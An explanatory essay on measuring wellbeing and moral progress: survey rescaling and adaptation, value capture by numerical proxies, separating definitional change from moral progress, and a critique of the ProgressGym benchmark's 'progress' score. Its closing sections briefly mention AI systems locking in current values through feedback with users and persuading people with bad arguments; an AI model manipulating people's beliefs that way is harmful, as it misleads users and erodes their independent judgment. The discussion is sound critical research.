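Suppose a survey asks a person to rate her life from 0 to 10, where 0 is the worst life she thinks possible and 10 is the best. If the worst life has a wellbeing of 0, the best 100 and her own 60, she answers 6. Twenty years later her life has improved to 72, but she has seen how much better a life can be, and the best life she thinks possible is now 120. She answers 6 again, because 72 is 60% of 120. Economists call this rescaling. A ministry that counted WELLBYs would record no gain. Keeping the survey's wording fixed guards against framing effects but wouldn't prevent rescaling.

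A randomized trial doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If a scheme improves participants' lives but also shows them what else is possible, their standards will rise while the control group's don't, and the trial will understate the benefit. Researchers can instead ask people in both years to rate the same short description of an imaginary person's life. If the average rating falls from 7 to 6, standards have probably risen, and the ministry might add about a point to the later answers. This correction assumes that people judge themselves and the imaginary person by the same standard. Researchers can also ask people to rate their own past again, but this relies on memory.

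Adaptation is different because the feelings themselves change. Someone who is promoted may be delighted for a year and then feel as she did before. Her answer is then accurate about her feelings, and the ministry has missed something only if welfare includes more than feelings.

The economist Amartya Sen thought that adaptation was most troubling among the very poor. People in lasting deprivation, such as a landless labourer or a wife whose husband dominates her, may learn to want little and take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure of satisfaction or desire can hide how badly off they are. He noticed a similar pattern in India, where people in the state of Kerala reported more illness than people in Bihar despite having a much higher life expectancy. Sen attributed this to Kerala's better schooling and medical care, which make people more likely to recognize an illness as treatable.

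Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who developed the capabilities approach alongside Sen, describes severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They didn't consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. Afterwards they were much more discontented. The programme would probably look harmful on a satisfaction survey, although the women had learned the truth about their health and living conditions and now had a reason to demand better.

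Dismissing every contented answer from someone with few advantages would be a mistake. Many disabled people report good lives, and an official who lowers their scores may not know what their lives are like. If contentment disappears when people learn of an alternative or can safely complain, that is one sign that it concealed deprivation. If a woman knows about other ways of living, could take them up and still prefers her own, an official has much less reason to overrule her.

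### When people adopt the measure as their value

A woman buys a step counter because she wants to be healthy. A year later she skips her weekly swim because it adds nothing to her total. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when people with rich and subtle values enter a setting where they find simplified, often numerical, versions of those values, and come to reason mainly from the simplified versions.

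Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases, but points out that simplified measures also have advantages, since true values can be too complicated to guide decisions. In the model he takes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the true value of a given situation stays the same while someone maximizes the proxy. In one of his examples, a university department maximizes its number of publications by flooding the journals with variations of the same paper. Its members can still see that their research has got worse, unless their values have been captured, in which case they may sincerely think it is better than ever.

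Value capture can also make an indicator look more valid. Researchers often check an indicator by seeing how well it correlates with what people say they care about. In another toy case, academics value the score M, here publications, and an unmeasured good U, such as originality. M and U vary equally and independently across departments, and the academics give M a weight of a:

value = a × M + (1 − a) × U

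| Weight on the score (a) | Correlation of the score with what people now value | Correlation of the score with what they valued at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

A validation study would show a great improvement even though the measure is as incomplete as it was at the start. Consulting the public about what to measure won't reveal the problem if the public has already adopted the measure. People who have never lived under the score, or who remember why it was introduced, are more likely to notice what is missing.

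A change of this kind can be an improvement. A hospital that starts counting infections may make its staff care about hand-washing, which they should have cared about all along. We can reasonably ask whether the staff can still say what the count is for, and whether they would abandon it if it stopped serving that purpose.

### Telling error from moral progress

For centuries English law held that a husband couldn't be guilty of raping his wife. In 1991 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, rejected this rule. Acts that had never counted as rape could now enter the crime statistics as rape, and anyone who compared only the totals before and after might have thought that marriages had become more violent. The earlier standard was wrong, and correcting it was moral progress, even though it could make an indicator look worse.

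Statisticians can protect a comparison from a change of definition by applying both definitions to both years:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Abuses by the old definition | 100 | 50 |
| Abuses by the new definition | 300 | 200 |
| Published count, by each year's own definition | 100 | 200 |

The published count doubles, although abuse fell by either definition. The ministry doesn't need to know which definition is better here. If the second year had 350 abuses by the new definition, it would need to know, because abuse would have fallen by the old definition and risen by the new one.

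Some evidence can distinguish a considered change of standard from a drift like the one in Levari's experiments. The ministry could give coders old and new cases in random order, without dates. If they judge an act more strictly only when it appears among mild ones, the change comes from contrast. The ministry could also check whether coders relax their standard if serious abuses become common again. Contrast would lead them to relax it, as Levari's students did when blue dots increased, but someone who has come to see that a wife can refuse her husband has no reason to change their mind because serious abuses have increased. People who have changed their standard for a reason can also usually name the feature that matters, here the lack of consent, and apply it even when they dislike the conclusion.

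None of these tests proves that a standard is right. A society could become consistently and sincerely stricter about blasphemy, and its coders would still pass every test. Whether blasphemy harms anyone is a moral question, and people with different moral views will answer it differently. The tests are still useful because they can rule out changes in the standard that nobody would defend after seeing what caused them.

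The ministry should also be careful about rewards. If it pays an agency to reduce recorded abuse, the agency gains by keeping the definition narrow and discouraging complaints, and the staff who teach residents to recognize mistreatment will seem to be making things worse.

### Nine centuries of moral change

Learning the direction of moral progress from history might seem to avoid the need to judge standards one by one. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, built tools for training AI systems to do this. They worry that language models trained on present-day opinion will reinforce its mistakes and help make them permanent, which they call value lock-in. They define moral progress as societal improvement in moral beliefs and practices, such as the abolition of slavery.

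The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and used it to train 18 language models, a smaller and a larger one for each of nine centuries. Each model stands in for the people of its century. The researchers use a questionnaire of 5,104 items to express each model's moral outlook as 19 numbers, so they can measure how close two outlooks are.

The framework includes three tasks for an AI system. In the first, the system must track human values as they change from century to century. In the second, it must predict the values of later centuries. In the third, the system and simulated humans influence each other. The system's output helps train the simulated humans, and the score depends on how close their values come to those that later people actually held.

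In the second and third tasks, Qiu and colleagues call the score a "measure of progress", and it gives extra credit for closeness to later centuries. For each century, the formula takes the best match with that century or any later one. An outlook identical to that of the ninth century in the series therefore earns full marks nine times, while one identical to the third earns full marks three times and usually less for the rest.

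This formula doesn't check whether later values were better. If researchers fed in the centuries in reverse order, it would reward a system for approaching the outlook of the 13th century. If the steps had been decades instead of centuries, it would have rewarded a system in the late 19th century for anticipating the spread of eugenics. The score measures how well a system follows or predicts a trend, and calling this progress assumes that the trend was good. Moral argument and the testimony of enslaved people give strong reasons, independent of the date, to think abolition was good.

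The trend in the texts may also differ from the trend in people's values. About two thirds of the text comes from a collection of mostly modern legal documents, so some of the change between centuries could be a change from sermons to court opinions. Nearly all of the text is in English, and few of the people with the most reason to object to the morals of 1300 left any writing. All 18 models also started from Llama 3, a modern model, so the medieval ones may retain some modern attitudes.

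Qiu and colleagues also mention that AI systems could help people reason about moral philosophy instead of extrapolating from data. If a system gave reasons for expecting a value to change, people could at least examine those reasons, although AI systems can also persuade people with bad arguments.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) examines the feedback between people and language models, using simulations and records of how people used OpenAI's GPT models. It reports sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of ideas after new versions came out. The paper describes this as consistent with models learning people's beliefs and feeding them back, though people may also have started using the new versions for different tasks. If such feedback is strong, a close match between an AI system and the values of a later generation is weaker evidence that the system anticipated moral progress,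 because the system may have helped to produce those values.
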